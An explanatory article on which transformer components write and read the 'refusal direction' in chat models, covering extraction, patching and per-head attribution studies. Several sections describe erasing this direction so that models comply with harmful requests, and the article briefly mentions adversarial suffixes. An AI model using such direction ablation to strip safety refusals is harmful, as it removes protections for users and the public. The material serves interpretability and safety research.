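# Which parts of a transformer write and read the refusal direction

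## What is the refusal direction, and what does it mean to write or read it?

Chat models are large language models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. A chat model will give a user a bread recipe, but when asked how to make a bomb, it usually opens with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and declines. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to trace a neural network's behavior to its internal computations, have studied models with public weights to find what differs inside the model between the two cases.

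Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that a single direction in a model's activations, usually called the refusal direction, controls refusal. Activations are the vectors of numbers that the network computes between prompt and reply, and a vector has a component along any direction, much as a walk to the north-east has a component to the north. The activations have a larger component along the refusal direction on harmful requests than on harmless ones, and changing that component changes whether the model refuses.

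The refusal direction does not compute anything itself, so some parts of the network must add the refusal signal and other parts must respond to it. These two jobs are called *writing* and *reading* the direction.

### How a transformer gets from text to the next token

Almost every current chat model is a decoder-only transformer, a network that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. "Decoder-only" means the network has no separate encoder, which the original transformer used to process the sentence it was translating. The software around the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so the reply grows one token at a time.

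The model starts by looking up a vector for each token, the token's embedding. From then on every token position carries a running vector of that same length, which is hundreds of numbers in small models and can reach the tens of thousands in large ones. This running vector is the residual stream. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer has a set of attention heads and an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, the feed-forward part). Each component takes in the running vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. For token position $i$ and layer $\ell$:

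$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the sum of what that layer's attention heads add, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what its MLP layer adds. Layer normalization also rescales each component's input, but most written versions of the formula omit this step.

In the formula, each layer adds to the residual stream without overwriting it. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out. What one layer adds stays available to every later layer unless some component cancels it by adding the negative. The paper describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, with layers that "read" from it and "write" to it.

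Attention heads move information between token positions. A head's output at position $i$ is a weighted sum over that position and all the positions before it:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The attention weights $A_{ij}$ determine how much the head takes from each position $j$. The weights for position $i$ add up to 1, so a head that takes more from one part of the prompt has to take less from the rest. The head computes the weights by matching a query vector from position $i$ against a key vector from each candidate position, and Elhage and colleagues call this part the query-key (QK) circuit. The matrix $W_{OV}$, the product of the head's value and output matrices, forms the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from those positions and in what form it writes this to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes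 the same split, with the head reading from the streams at earlier positions and writing to the current one.

An MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately and adds the result to the stream. It has no access to other positions, so at the end of a prompt it can respond to the beginning only if an attention head has first carried the information over. According to the overview *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), researchers often treat MLP layers as the part of the network where more abstract concepts enter the stream.

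After the last layer, the model compares the final vector at the last position with a learned vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison yields a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A refusal begins when a token such as "Sorry" is more probable than the first word of a helpful answer.

### The tokens between the request and the reply

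The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a chat template surrounds each message with special tokens that separate the messages, and that the prompt ends with the tokens that open the assistant's turn. These closing template tokens are the same for every request. Because they come after the request, attention heads at their positions can copy information from it, unlike heads at the template tokens before the request. The model computes the first token of its reply at the last of these closing tokens.

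Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, tested how much refusal depends on the short stretch of template tokens after the request. In six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, they paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length in tokens. While a model processed the harmful request, they replaced value vectors (the information that attention heads copy) with those from the harmless one, either at the request tokens or at the template tokens. Swapping at the template tokens moved the model a long way toward compliance, even when they changed only a small number of influential heads. Swapping at the request tokens did much less, and in most models a wide gap remained as they included more heads. They measured compliance with a linear probe on the model's final activations rather than by judging full replies, so the result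 concerns the first step of the answer. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) provides cruder evidence for the same conclusion. It found that chat models refuse harmful requests far less often when the prompt omits the tokens after the request.

### Extracting the direction

Since the template positions carry so much of the decision, Arditi and colleagues looked for the refusal signal there. Their method, difference-in-means, needs two sets of requests. The harmful ones came from collections that researchers use for safety testing, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a large set of everyday instructions. They ran the model on both sets, recorded the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and template position $i$, and subtracted one average from the other:

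$$r_i^{\ell} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harm}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harm}}} x_i^{\ell}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{safe}}|}\sum_{q \in D_{\text{safe}}} x_i^{\ell}(q)$$

$D_{\text{harm}}$ and $D_{\text{safe}}$ are the two sets of requests, and $x_i^{\ell}(p)$ is the activation on request $p$. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual requests and keeps the systematic differences between the sets. When only the direction matters, researchers scale the vector to length 1 and write it as $\hat r$.

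Each combination of layer and template position gives one candidate direction, so a model with 32 layers and five closing template tokens has 160 candidates. To choose one, Arditi and colleagues scored the candidates on requests they had not used to compute the averages. Erasing a good candidate lowers refusal of harmful requests and barely changes the model's output on harmless requests. Adding it raises refusal of harmless requests. They also excluded the last layers, where a vector may do little more than encode the opening words of a refusal.

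The selected directions tend to come from around the middle of the network, but the exact layer and token position are chosen empirically and differ from model to model. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) applied the same procedure to three newer models. They selected layer 15 of 26 and the last prompt token in Gemma 2 2B; layer 12 of 28 and the fourth-from-last token in Llama 3.2 3B; and layer 20 of 36 and the eighth-from-last token in Qwen 3 8B.

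A vector derived from one layer's activations is also useful for studying other layers. All components share the same residual stream, so, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) notes, researchers can treat a direction in it as global even if it came from a single layer.

### Erasing it and adding it

A difference between averages shows only a correlation. In the April 2024 post that previewed their paper, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Arditi and colleagues hypothesized that many kinds of harmful request lead to one intermediate feature, and that once this feature is in the residual stream, it causes the model to produce text in a sort of "should refuse" mode. If so, erasing the feature should block refusal and adding it should cause refusal. They ran both tests on 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2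 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

For the erasure test they used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark that covers ten categories of harm. They set the activations' component along $\hat r$ to zero at every layer and token position, and left everything perpendicular to it unchanged. They then checked whether each reply contained a stock refusal phrase and whether Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, judged its content safe. The second check is needed because a model can avoid the stock phrases and still give a harmless non-answer. Without the intervention, the models refused nearly all of the requests. With the direction erased, most of the refusals disappeared and the models produced content that the classifier marked as unsafe. This shows that refusal in these models depends on the direction, because removing that component changed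 how the same model responded to the same prompt.

In the addition test, the researchers instead added the vector on harmless instructions from Alpaca, at all token positions but only at the layer it came from. The models began to refuse ordinary requests. Gemma 7B declined to list five books on machine learning, saying that doing so would be "unethical and potentially harmful", and when asked why gamification matters in education, it replied that gamification had no place there and could be addictive. It gave several sentences of invented justification to fit the topic rather than a stock apology, which supports the idea of a mode that governs a whole reply. For the preview post, the researchers had picked each direction only for its effect when erased, so the selection did not guarantee that adding it would work.

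Later groups have repeated both results, with variations. Cheng and colleagues subtracted the vector at a single layer instead of erasing it everywhere, and their three models then complied with 80, 85 and 83 percent of 100 harmful prompts. When they added it, the models answered only 0, 3 and 2 percent of 100 harmless prompts. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses both interventions as a routine check that an extracted direction is the right one. It also tried erasure on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The probability of the correct letter hardly moved, so erasure does not work by damaging the model's knowledge of the answers. Arditi and colleagues warned in their post that the finding might not carry over to future models, but so far it has carried over at least to these small ones. Their paper also measured how the direction is affected by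 adversarial suffixes, which are machine-optimized strings that make a model comply.

### What the direction stands for

The tests do not establish that the vector represents refusal specifically. Arditi and colleagues chose the name "refusal direction" for convenience and said that the vector might represent another concept, such as "harm" or "danger", or nothing that a person could interpret. The vector is the difference between two averages, one over harmful requests, nearly all of which chat models refuse, and one over harmless requests, which they answer. The averages therefore differ both in what the user asked for and in what the model was about to do, and subtraction cannot separate the two. The two tests cannot separate them either, because a signal for "this is dangerous" would also produce refusals when added and prevent them when erased.

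To separate harmfulness from refusal, researchers need requests on which the two differ, such as harmful requests that a model accepts. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* used such cases and identified a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Adding the refusal direction tended to bring out a refusal without changing the model's answer to a question about whether the request was harmful. In a discussion of the work, one of the researchers called the name "refusal direction" mainly a functional description, so the term is safe to use if it means that steering along the vector makes the model output refusal words.

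### Writing and reading, exactly

With a unit vector $\hat r$ in hand, writing has a precise meaning. A component writes the refusal direction at position $i$ if its output there, $c_i$, has a nonzero component along $\hat r$. The amount is the projection

$$w_c = \hat r \cdot c_i$$

Positive values push toward refusal, negative values push against it, and a component whose output is perpendicular to $\hat r$ writes nothing, however large that output may be. Because the stream is a sum, the amounts add up too:

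$$\hat r \cdot x_i^{\ell} = \hat r \cdot x_i^{0} + \sum_{c} \hat r \cdot c_i$$

where the sum runs over all heads and MLP layers up to layer $\ell$. In the per-head figures of *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), for example, the strongest writer adds 0.742 along the direction while another head, one layer earlier, takes 0.130 away.

A component's effect on refusal depends on how much more it writes to the refusal direction on harmful requests than on harmless ones. A component that writes the same amount on every prompt doesn't help the model tell the two apart, even if that amount is large.

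A component reads the refusal direction if its output changes when the amount of $\hat r$ in its input changes and the rest of the input stays the same. In an attention head, the direction may affect the queries or keys, which determine the positions the head takes information from, or the values, which determine what it copies. An MLP layer reads the direction through its input weights. The final comparison with the vocabulary can also read it, if $\hat r$ overlaps with the learned vectors of words like "Sorry". Reading can't be broken down into a simple sum as writing can, because attention weights and MLP layers are nonlinear. One component can both read and write the direction, taking in a weak refusal signal and adding a stronger one.

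The rest of the input has to stay the same because erasing the direction can also change what other components write. Suppose a head in layer 14 reads the direction and adds a different vector, which an MLP layer in layer 20 reads. Erasing the direction then changes the MLP layer's output, even though that layer does not read the direction itself.

### Why the vector does not show which parts produce or use it

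Both tests of Arditi and colleagues act directly on the residual stream, so neither identifies the individual components that write or read the direction. Erasing the direction at every layer and position removes every writer's contribution and prevents every reader from using it, all at once. Adding the vector skips the writers, and it shows that the later layers can turn the vector into a refusal, but not which of them do. The vector itself does not identify the writers either, because the difference in means would be the same whether one head wrote all of it or a hundred components each wrote a little.

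The vector is not unique. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, Cheng and colleagues compared the difference-in-means vector with two others that they trained, one on example replies and one on pairs of contrasting replies. All three steer refusal, but their pairwise cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). A vector can therefore control refusal without being the exact one that the model's components write.

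Arditi and colleagues first looked for the heads and neurons that matter for refusal. They used activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another, along with related methods. They found the rough outline of a circuit but struggled to learn much from it, so they turned from components to directions. In their post, they acknowledged that two steps remained poorly understood: how the model derives the direction from the words of a harmful request, and how later layers turn it into the words of a refusal. Two years later, Cheng and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked an interpretable explanation of how adding such a vector changes what a model says. Finding one means going back to the individual heads and MLP layers and measuring what each contributes.

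## How is one component's contribution to refusal measured?

At the last template token, the residual stream in Llama 2 7B Chat is a sum of 1,057 vectors: the token's embedding, the outputs of 1,024 attention heads and the outputs of 32 MLP layers. Researchers measure how much one of these matters for refusal in two ways. With attribution, they run the model once and calculate how far a component's output pushes toward refusal. With an intervention, they change the component's output and run the model again to see whether it still refuses. Attribution takes little compute and can cover every component at once, but only an intervention can show that the refusal depends on the component.

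### Direct attribution to the refusal direction

The amount $w_c = \hat r \cdot c_i$ from the previous section measures how much of the signal at a position the component put there itself. Researchers call this measurement direct attribution to the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues used it to compare attention heads.

In a simple invented example, a model has two-dimensional activations and a unit-length refusal direction $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$. Three components write to the last template token while the model processes a harmful request.

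| Component | Vector it writes | Projection onto $\hat r$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (3, 4) | 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 | 5 |
| Head B | (4, −3) | 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 | 0 |
| MLP layer | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.6 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.8 | −1 |
| Total | (6.4, 0.2) | 0.6 × 6.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 | 4 |

Heads A and B write equally long vectors, but B's is perpendicular to the refusal direction, so it adds nothing to the signal. The MLP layer subtracts a little of what A adds.

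If head A writes (1.2, 1.6) on a harmless request, it contributes 2 there, so only 3 of the 5 units it contributes on the harmful request separate the two. Researchers therefore often report the difference in contribution between harmful and harmless requests, averaged over many prompts.

### Direct attribution to output tokens

The target can also be the first word of the reply. Each vocabulary token $t$ has a learned vector $u_t$, and researchers can combine these vectors into a direction that points from a helpful answer toward a refusal:

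$$d = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R} u_t - u_a$$

Here $R$ is a set of refusal tokens such as "Sorry", and $a$ is the first token of a helpful answer. A component's attribution is $\Lambda(c_i) \cdot d$, where $\Lambda$ rescales the component's output as the model's final layer normalization would. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) uses this version to study how three chat models refuse harmful requests and politically censored questions. It takes $a$ from each model's own answer to a matched harmless prompt.

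The two targets can give very different results for the same component. A head in the middle of the network may write a lot of the refusal direction but hardly affect the output tokens directly, because later layers turn the direction into words. A late MLP layer may do the opposite. The claim that a component "writes refusal" is therefore ambiguous unless the target is specified. In Frank's experiments, a head that the interventions identified as important ranked low in attribution to output tokens.

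The choice of answer token $a$ also affects which heads rank highest. Frank ranked all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B under several definitions of $a$. Replacing the model's own first word with a fixed word, "The", barely changed the overall ranking (correlation about 0.98). But only two of the top five heads stayed in the top five, so reporting just the few strongest heads means reporting the least stable part of the ranking.

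Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measured whole modules, meaning all the attention heads of a layer together or its MLP layer. They defined the refusal evidence in a residual-stream vector $x$ as

$$\mathrm{RES}(x) = \log \sum_{t \in R} e^{z_t(x)} - \log \sum_{t \in C} e^{z_t(x)}$$

where $z_t(x)$ is the score that token $t$ would get if the model went straight from $x$ to its output, and $C$ is a set of tokens that begin compliant answers. A module's score is the evidence just after it minus the evidence just before it. Weng and colleagues then subtracted the average score on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. A module might still get a high score because it writes strongly toward all sorts of words, so they repeated the measurement with 16 matched control vocabularies and compared the results. A module with no preference for refusal words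 should write about as much toward the control words.

### Activation patching in both directions

Attribution describes what a component added in one run, and researchers use activation patching to find out what would have happened without that addition. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs. The first run processes one prompt and stores the activations, the second processes a contrasting prompt, and the third repeats the second with one component's output replaced by its output from the first.

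For refusal, the two prompts are a harmful request $p$, such as "How do I make a bomb?", and a harmless one $q$, such as "How do I make a cake?". Let $M$ be some measure of refusal, for instance the score of "Sorry" minus the score of "Sure". Researchers can then swap in either direction:

$$N_c = \frac{M(p) - M(p;\, c \leftarrow q)}{M(p) - M(q)} \qquad\qquad S_c = \frac{M(q;\, c \leftarrow p) - M(q)}{M(p) - M(q)}$$

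$M(p;\, c \leftarrow q)$ is the value of $M$ when the model processes $p$ but component $c$ outputs what it produced on $q$. $N_c$ measures necessity, or how much of the refusal disappears on a harmful request when only this component's output is replaced with its output on a harmless one. $S_c$ measures sufficiency, or how much refusal appears on a harmless request when only this component's output is replaced with its output on a harmful one. For either score, 0 means that the swap left $M$ unchanged and 1 means that it closed the whole gap in $M$ between the two prompts. Frank's tests have the same form, but their $M$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the model's ordinary answer to the harmless prompt, which is high when the model assigns that answer a low probability.

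A component can be necessary for refusal but not sufficient, or the reverse, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows with logic gates. Suppose a model refuses only when two heads both signal harm. Replacing either head's output with its output from a harmless run stops the refusal, so both heads count as necessary. Inserting the harmful output of just one head into a harmless run does nothing, so neither counts as sufficient. If one signal is enough, each head is sufficient, and neither is necessary because the other still triggers refusal. A researcher who tests only necessity or only sufficiency can therefore miss components that matter.

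In an early experiment on Llama 2 7B Chat, inserting the outputs a few attention heads produce on harmful requests was enough to make the model refuse harmless ones. The model still strongly refused harmful requests when the researchers inserted the heads' harmless-request outputs or disabled those heads altogether. Arditi took this as a sign that other pathways can trigger refusal.

A sufficiency test can overstate the role of heads in later layers. A late head's output on a harmful request already reflects what earlier layers computed about the request, so inserting that output may cause a refusal even if the head played no part in recognizing the harm. Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If the harmful request also differs in length or topic, the test will pick up components that respond to those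 differences too.

### Knocking out heads and attention edges

A knockout disables a component without a matched prompt to take a replacement from. Researchers set the head's output to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and measure how far refusal falls:

$$K_h = M(p) - M(p;\, h \leftarrow 0)$$

The same intervention can show which later components depend on the disabled one. Frank knocked out a suspected gate head (one that starts a refusal signal that later heads strengthen) and then recalculated the output attribution of selected later heads. Disabling almost any head slightly disturbs the layers above it, so Frank also knocked out ten random heads from similar depths, using 20 prompt pairs in Qwen3-8B. The later heads' contributions fell by an average of 10.5 percent after the gate knockout and 3.9 percent after the random ones. Without this comparison, more than a third of the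 drop could have been mistaken for an effect specific to the gate.

Attention knockout is finer. It leaves the head in place and blocks what position $i$ can take from a chosen group of positions $G$, such as the tokens of the request. Researchers set the attention scores for those pairs to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weights zero. The remaining weights still have to add up to 1, so they grow:

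$$A'_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & j \in G \\[4pt] \dfrac{A_{ij}}{1 - \sum_{k \in G} A_{ik}} & j \notin G \end{cases}$$

Suppose head A in the invented model gives 80 percent of its attention to the request and 20 percent to the template. It would write 6 units of refusal if it attended only to the request and 1 unit if it attended only to the template, so its contribution is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5, as in the table. If the request is blocked, all the attention goes to the template and the head writes 1 unit, so 4 of the 5 units depend on access to the request. Disabling the head would reduce its contribution to 0.

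Knockouts and ordinary patches affect everything downstream, while path patching passes the changed output to one chosen later component and gives every other component the original. Heimersheim and Nanda use it to tell whether a head affects the reply only through a later component or also directly, with the later component strengthening or weakening its signal. Ordinary patching can't distinguish these two cases.

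### Tracing the direction back through a head

The methods so far start from what a component wrote. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, start from the refusal direction and work backward to what a head must copy in order to write it. Inside a head, the information it has gathered forms a short vector $z$, which the output matrix $W_O$ converts into a vector for the residual stream. A matrix can move from one side of a dot product to the other if it is transposed:

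$$(W_O z) \cdot \hat r = z \cdot (W_O^{\top} \hat r)$$

So $W_O^{\top} \hat r$ is the direction inside the head that corresponds to refusal, and projecting $z$ onto it gives the same number as direct attribution. The same step with the head's value matrix $W_V$ leads back to the head's input. With $q_h = W_V^{\top} W_O^{\top} \hat r$, and layer normalization left out, the head's contribution becomes

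$$\hat r \cdot h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(q_h \cdot x_j)$$

with one term for each token that the head attends to. This shows which words of a prompt supply the signal, and which feature of their vectors the head converts into refusal. The 6 and 1 in the attention example are values of $q_h \cdot x_j$ for a request token and a template token.

Yin and colleagues repeat this step down through the layers, summing $q_h$ over all the heads in a layer and treating the sum as the refusal direction for the layer below. The result is rougher than a single step because the sum gives every head its full weight no matter where the head attends, and it omits $\hat r$, which the residual stream carries upward unchanged. The method also skips the MLP layers, because their nonlinear functions rule out an exact version of this step. Yin and colleagues call this a choice of scope and do not claim that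 MLP layers are unimportant. The traced directions suggest possible routes through attention heads, which an intervention has to confirm.

### Why attribution and necessity can disagree

Suppose the invented model also has a head C, in a later layer than head A, that writes nothing while A is working. The table then stays the same. If A is disabled and nothing else changes, the total falls from 4 to −1, a loss equal to A's attribution of 5. But if C writes (2.1, 2.8) when A is disabled, it contributes 3.5, so the total is 2.5 and the loss is only 1.5. If the model refuses whenever the total is above 2, it still refuses. Someone who counts refusals would conclude that A is not necessary, although A has the highest attribution in the model.

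Researchers call a head like C a backup head. The invented figures are based on a study of this kind of self-repair, cited by Heimersheim and Nanda, in which later components compensated for about 0.7 of the lost contribution. Because repair is usually incomplete, a continuous measure still shows some of the loss when a count of refusals may not. Disabling A and C together would also reveal the part of the loss that C compensates for.

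Attribution can also understate a component's effect. Head B has an attribution of 0, but a later MLP layer might read B's vector and respond by writing 3 units of refusal. Attribution would assign those units to the MLP layer, even though knocking out B would remove them. To isolate such indirect effects, Weng and colleagues swapped the attention outputs in a group of earlier layers between a harmful and a harmless prompt, and measured how far the refusal evidence at the output moved. They repeated the swap while holding the MLP outputs in a group of later layers at their original values. The part of the effect that disappeared must have passed through those MLP layers, and the rest took some other route. As a control, they held the attention outputs of the same later layers fixed instead.

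Layer normalization causes a different problem because the model rescales the stream before each component reads it. Later layers therefore receive the refusal signal relative to the length of the whole stream vector. In the invented model, the total vector (6.4, 0.2) has a length of about 6.4, so the signal of 4 is 0.62 of that length. Without head B, the total is (2.4, 3.2), which has a length of 4, so the same signal makes up the full length. Head B therefore reduces the normalized signal by more than a third, even though its attribution is zero.

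Every way of handling normalization has drawbacks. Frank calculates the scale once from the full stream and holds it fixed for every component. The contributions then still add up, but they do not measure what would happen if a component were missing. Weng and colleagues normalize the whole stream before and after each module. This captures the rescaling, but it makes a module's measured contribution depend on what earlier layers have written. Yin and colleagues leave normalization out because they argue that it scales all components at a token equally and should not change their ranking. Normalization does affect real results, however. When Frank knocked out a head in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, the output attributions of heads in layers 8 and 12 shifted slightly, even though those layers run before layer 13 and cannot depend on it. Frank noted that the changed final scale can cause such shifts,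 and did not count these heads as dependent.

### Baselines, unnatural activations and broken replies

Every intervention replaces the component's original output with something else, and the measured contribution depends on the replacement. Head A writes 5 units on the harmful request and 2 on the harmless one. Before any backup by other components, setting its output on the harmful request to zero removes 5 units, and swapping in its harmless output removes 3. Both numbers are correct, but zeroing measures everything the head does, including anything unrelated to harm, while the swap measures only its response to the difference between the requests. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer swaps because zero has no special meaning for an activation and using an average is only slightly better.

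Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, which the model may never produce by itself. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying reward models, describes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction. Later layers then receive inputs unlike any they processed in training, and the output may change for reasons unrelated to refusal.

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the method of corrupting a prompt matters in GPT-2 models, which have no refusal training. They either added random noise to the embeddings of key words or replaced the words with similar ones. On factual questions, noise made the most important MLP layers look two to five times as important as word replacement did. When the task was to complete a sentence with the right name, the two methods picked out different heads. Under noise, one head that earlier work had found to help seemed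 to hurt, and its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared. Zhang and Nanda take this as tentative evidence that noise breaks the model's normal mechanisms, and they recommend replacing words. The equivalent in refusal research is to compare a harmful and a harmless request that differ in as few words as possible.

The measure $M$ can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a token's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability, so they trust differences between scores more than probabilities. But damaging the model also changes these differences. On a harmful request, "Sorry" starts with a much higher score than "Sure". Any intervention that pushes the model toward random guessing narrows that gap, which looks like a loss of refusal.

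Phrase matching has a cruder form of the same weakness, since it counts a knockout that reduces the model to gibberish as a complete removal of refusal. Arditi and colleagues also ran a safety classifier, which exposes these cases because gibberish contains no harmful instructions.

Even a clear change in the internal signal may not affect what the model writes. In Phi-4-mini, Frank compared human refusal labels for 96 replies with how much each intervention changed the residual stream's projection onto a harmful-minus-harmless direction. The correlation was 0.43 across all interventions, but −0.09 after Frank removed the average differences between them. The second figure is uncertain because the replies varied very little under three of the five interventions.

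## Which attention heads and MLP layers write the refusal direction?

In 2023, before they had a refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues used activation patching to look for the parts of Llama 2 7B Chat that produce refusal. They narrowed the search from whole slices of the residual stream to six attention heads. Two studies from 2026 started from the direction and calculated how much each component adds along it. One ranks the individual heads of OLMo-3 7B. The other compares MLP layers with attention sublayers (all the heads in a layer together) in four other models.

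### Six heads in Llama 2 7B Chat

The researchers wrote 32 requests of the form "Tell me how to make a ...". Half ended in a harmful object, such as a bomb, a gun or a virus, and half in a harmless one, such as a pie or a teddy bear. Only the object changed, so the phrasing could not explain a difference between the two groups. They measured refusal as the score of "Sorry" minus the score of "Sure" at the last token of the prompt, which separated the two groups cleanly.

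They first copied the residual stream from harmful runs into harmless ones, one layer and one token position at a time. As expected, the refusal score rose when they copied it at the object's token in an early layer, which in effect changes the request from a pie to a bomb, and at the last token in a late layer, which replaces an answer the model has already worked out. They also found an unexpected signal in layers 5 to 15 at the opening bracket of the template marker that closes the user's message, a token that is identical in every prompt. Patching it at layer 9 made the model refuse to make a pie, so the patched activation carried a signal to refuse without the identity of the harmful object.

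To find which components wrote this signal, the researchers patched them individually at the bracket. Attention heads in layers 5 to 10 accounted for most of the effect, and six of the model's 1,024 heads scored above the researchers' cutoff of 0.005. Patching in only these six heads' outputs from the harmful run made the model weakly refuse harmless requests, and doubling the patch's strength made the refusal explicit. In preliminary repeats with different prompt templates, four heads appeared every time.

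The researchers also computed the difference between each of the six heads' mean outputs on harmful and harmless requests. The six vectors pointed in similar directions, and their average was an early version of the refusal direction. Adding this average at the bracket in layers 5 to 10 made the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it suppressed refusal.

The model still refused harmful requests when the researchers replaced the six heads' outputs with their outputs from harmless requests, and also when they ablated the heads. So the heads are not necessary for refusal, though they are sufficient.

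Disabling the six heads removes only what those heads write, while subtracting a vector from the stream lowers the signal no matter which component wrote it. If subtraction works and disabling the heads doesn't, other components probably write a similar signal. They may do so all the time, or only when the six heads are disabled, like the backup head in the previous section's invented example, and neither test can tell these two cases apart. The requests also covered only one kind of harm, making dangerous objects, so other kinds may depend on other heads.

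The blog post *a replication of the initial experiments on the 'Refusal Mechanism'* repeats the procedure on Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B with single-token objects. The signal appeared in layers 8 to 15, at the full stop that ends the request rather than at a template token. Eleven heads passed the same cutoff of 0.005. Patching attention outputs at the full stop restored 0.77 of the refusal score, nearly all of it by layer 15, so attention at that position does not account for the whole effect.

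Steering with the heads' vector worked much less well than in Llama 2. It caused refusals in the 9B model only after the author multiplied it by more than 26, and it failed in the 2B model. A difference vector not limited to the selected heads steered both models toward refusal, as one would expect if the eleven heads write only a small part of the signal. Neither vector stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, so the Llama 2 suppression result did not replicate.

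### One strong head and a long tail in OLMo-3

Patching with a cutoff gives a short list of heads and no measure of what the list leaves out. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* provides that measure for OLMo-3 7B Instruct, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The direction comes from layer 16 of 32, at the template token just before the assistant's turn opens. These ten heads have the largest scores:

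| Head | Write along the refusal direction | Channel-matched specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, head 23 | +0.742 | +0.756 |
| Layer 15, head 2 | +0.302 | +0.368 |
| Layer 14, head 19 | +0.334 | +0.347 |
| Layer 15, head 0 | +0.265 | +0.285 |
| Layer 11, head 20 | +0.246 | +0.274 |
| Layer 16, head 21 | +0.172 | +0.197 |
| Layer 14, head 22 | +0.178 | +0.193 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.175 | +0.189 |
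| Layer 13, head 29 | +0.139 | +0.144 |
| Layer 15, head 15 | −0.130 | −0.142 |

The first column of numbers is direct attribution to the refusal direction. The second, which determines the ranking, compares that contribution with a channel-matched control. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a companion note by the same author, explains that this control replaces a head's output with its mean or with its output from another prompt, rather than with zero. A head that adds the same amount of the refusal direction on every prompt therefore scores near zero in the second column.

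In OLMo-3 the correction is small, but it changes some of the rankings. Head 19 of layer 14 writes more than head 2 of layer 15 but ranks below it after the correction.

Head 23 of layer 16 writes more than twice as much as any other head, but it accounts for only 11.7 percent of the total specificity. The top ten heads together account for 45 percent, and it takes 67 heads to reach 80 percent. These percentages match the scores only if the total is the sum of the scores' absolute values. The top ten then add up to about 2.90, out of an implied total of roughly 6.5. If the one negative score among them were subtracted instead, the top ten would account for about 40 percent. The percentages therefore show how the writing is distributed across heads, counting pushes for and against refusal alike, rather than each head's share of the net signal.

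Head 15 of layer 15 is the only head in the table with a negative score, meaning it writes against refusal. Three other heads in the same layer write toward refusal. The four heads together contribute 0.612, so measuring the layer's attention as a whole would show a solid contribution to refusal and miss the head that works against it. None of the ten heads in the table simply copies a clean harm signal from the request.

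MLP layers supply 38 percent of the write at this token. The first version of the analysis gave 23 percent, because OLMo-3 has an unusual design that breaks the simple sum of contributions. Most transformers normalize what a component takes in. OLMo-3 normalizes what the attention heads or the MLP layer have computed, just before adding it to the stream. If $x$ is the summed output of a layer's heads and $d$ is the length of the vector, the model multiplies $x$ by

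$$g = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k} x_k^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

where $\gamma$ is a learned scale for each dimension and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The true contribution of head $h$ at position $i$ is therefore $\hat r \cdot (g \odot h_i)$, where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Since $g$ depends on the whole of $x$, one head with a very large output shrinks what the other heads in its layer add.

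Reblitz-Richardson found the problem by checking whether the contributions of all heads, all MLP layers and the embedding added up to the amount of refusal direction present at layer 16. They came to 3.05 times that amount. The original check rejected only ratios below 0.90, so it let the inflated figure pass. With the factor $g$ included, the ratio was 0.9999. A per-head ranking for any model that normalizes outputs in this way may have the same error if it is reported without this check.

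Llama 3.1 8B has the usual design and needed no correction. Its contributions added up to 1.0008 times the measured amount. Many heads wrote to the refusal direction, and MLP layers supplied 30 percent of the total.

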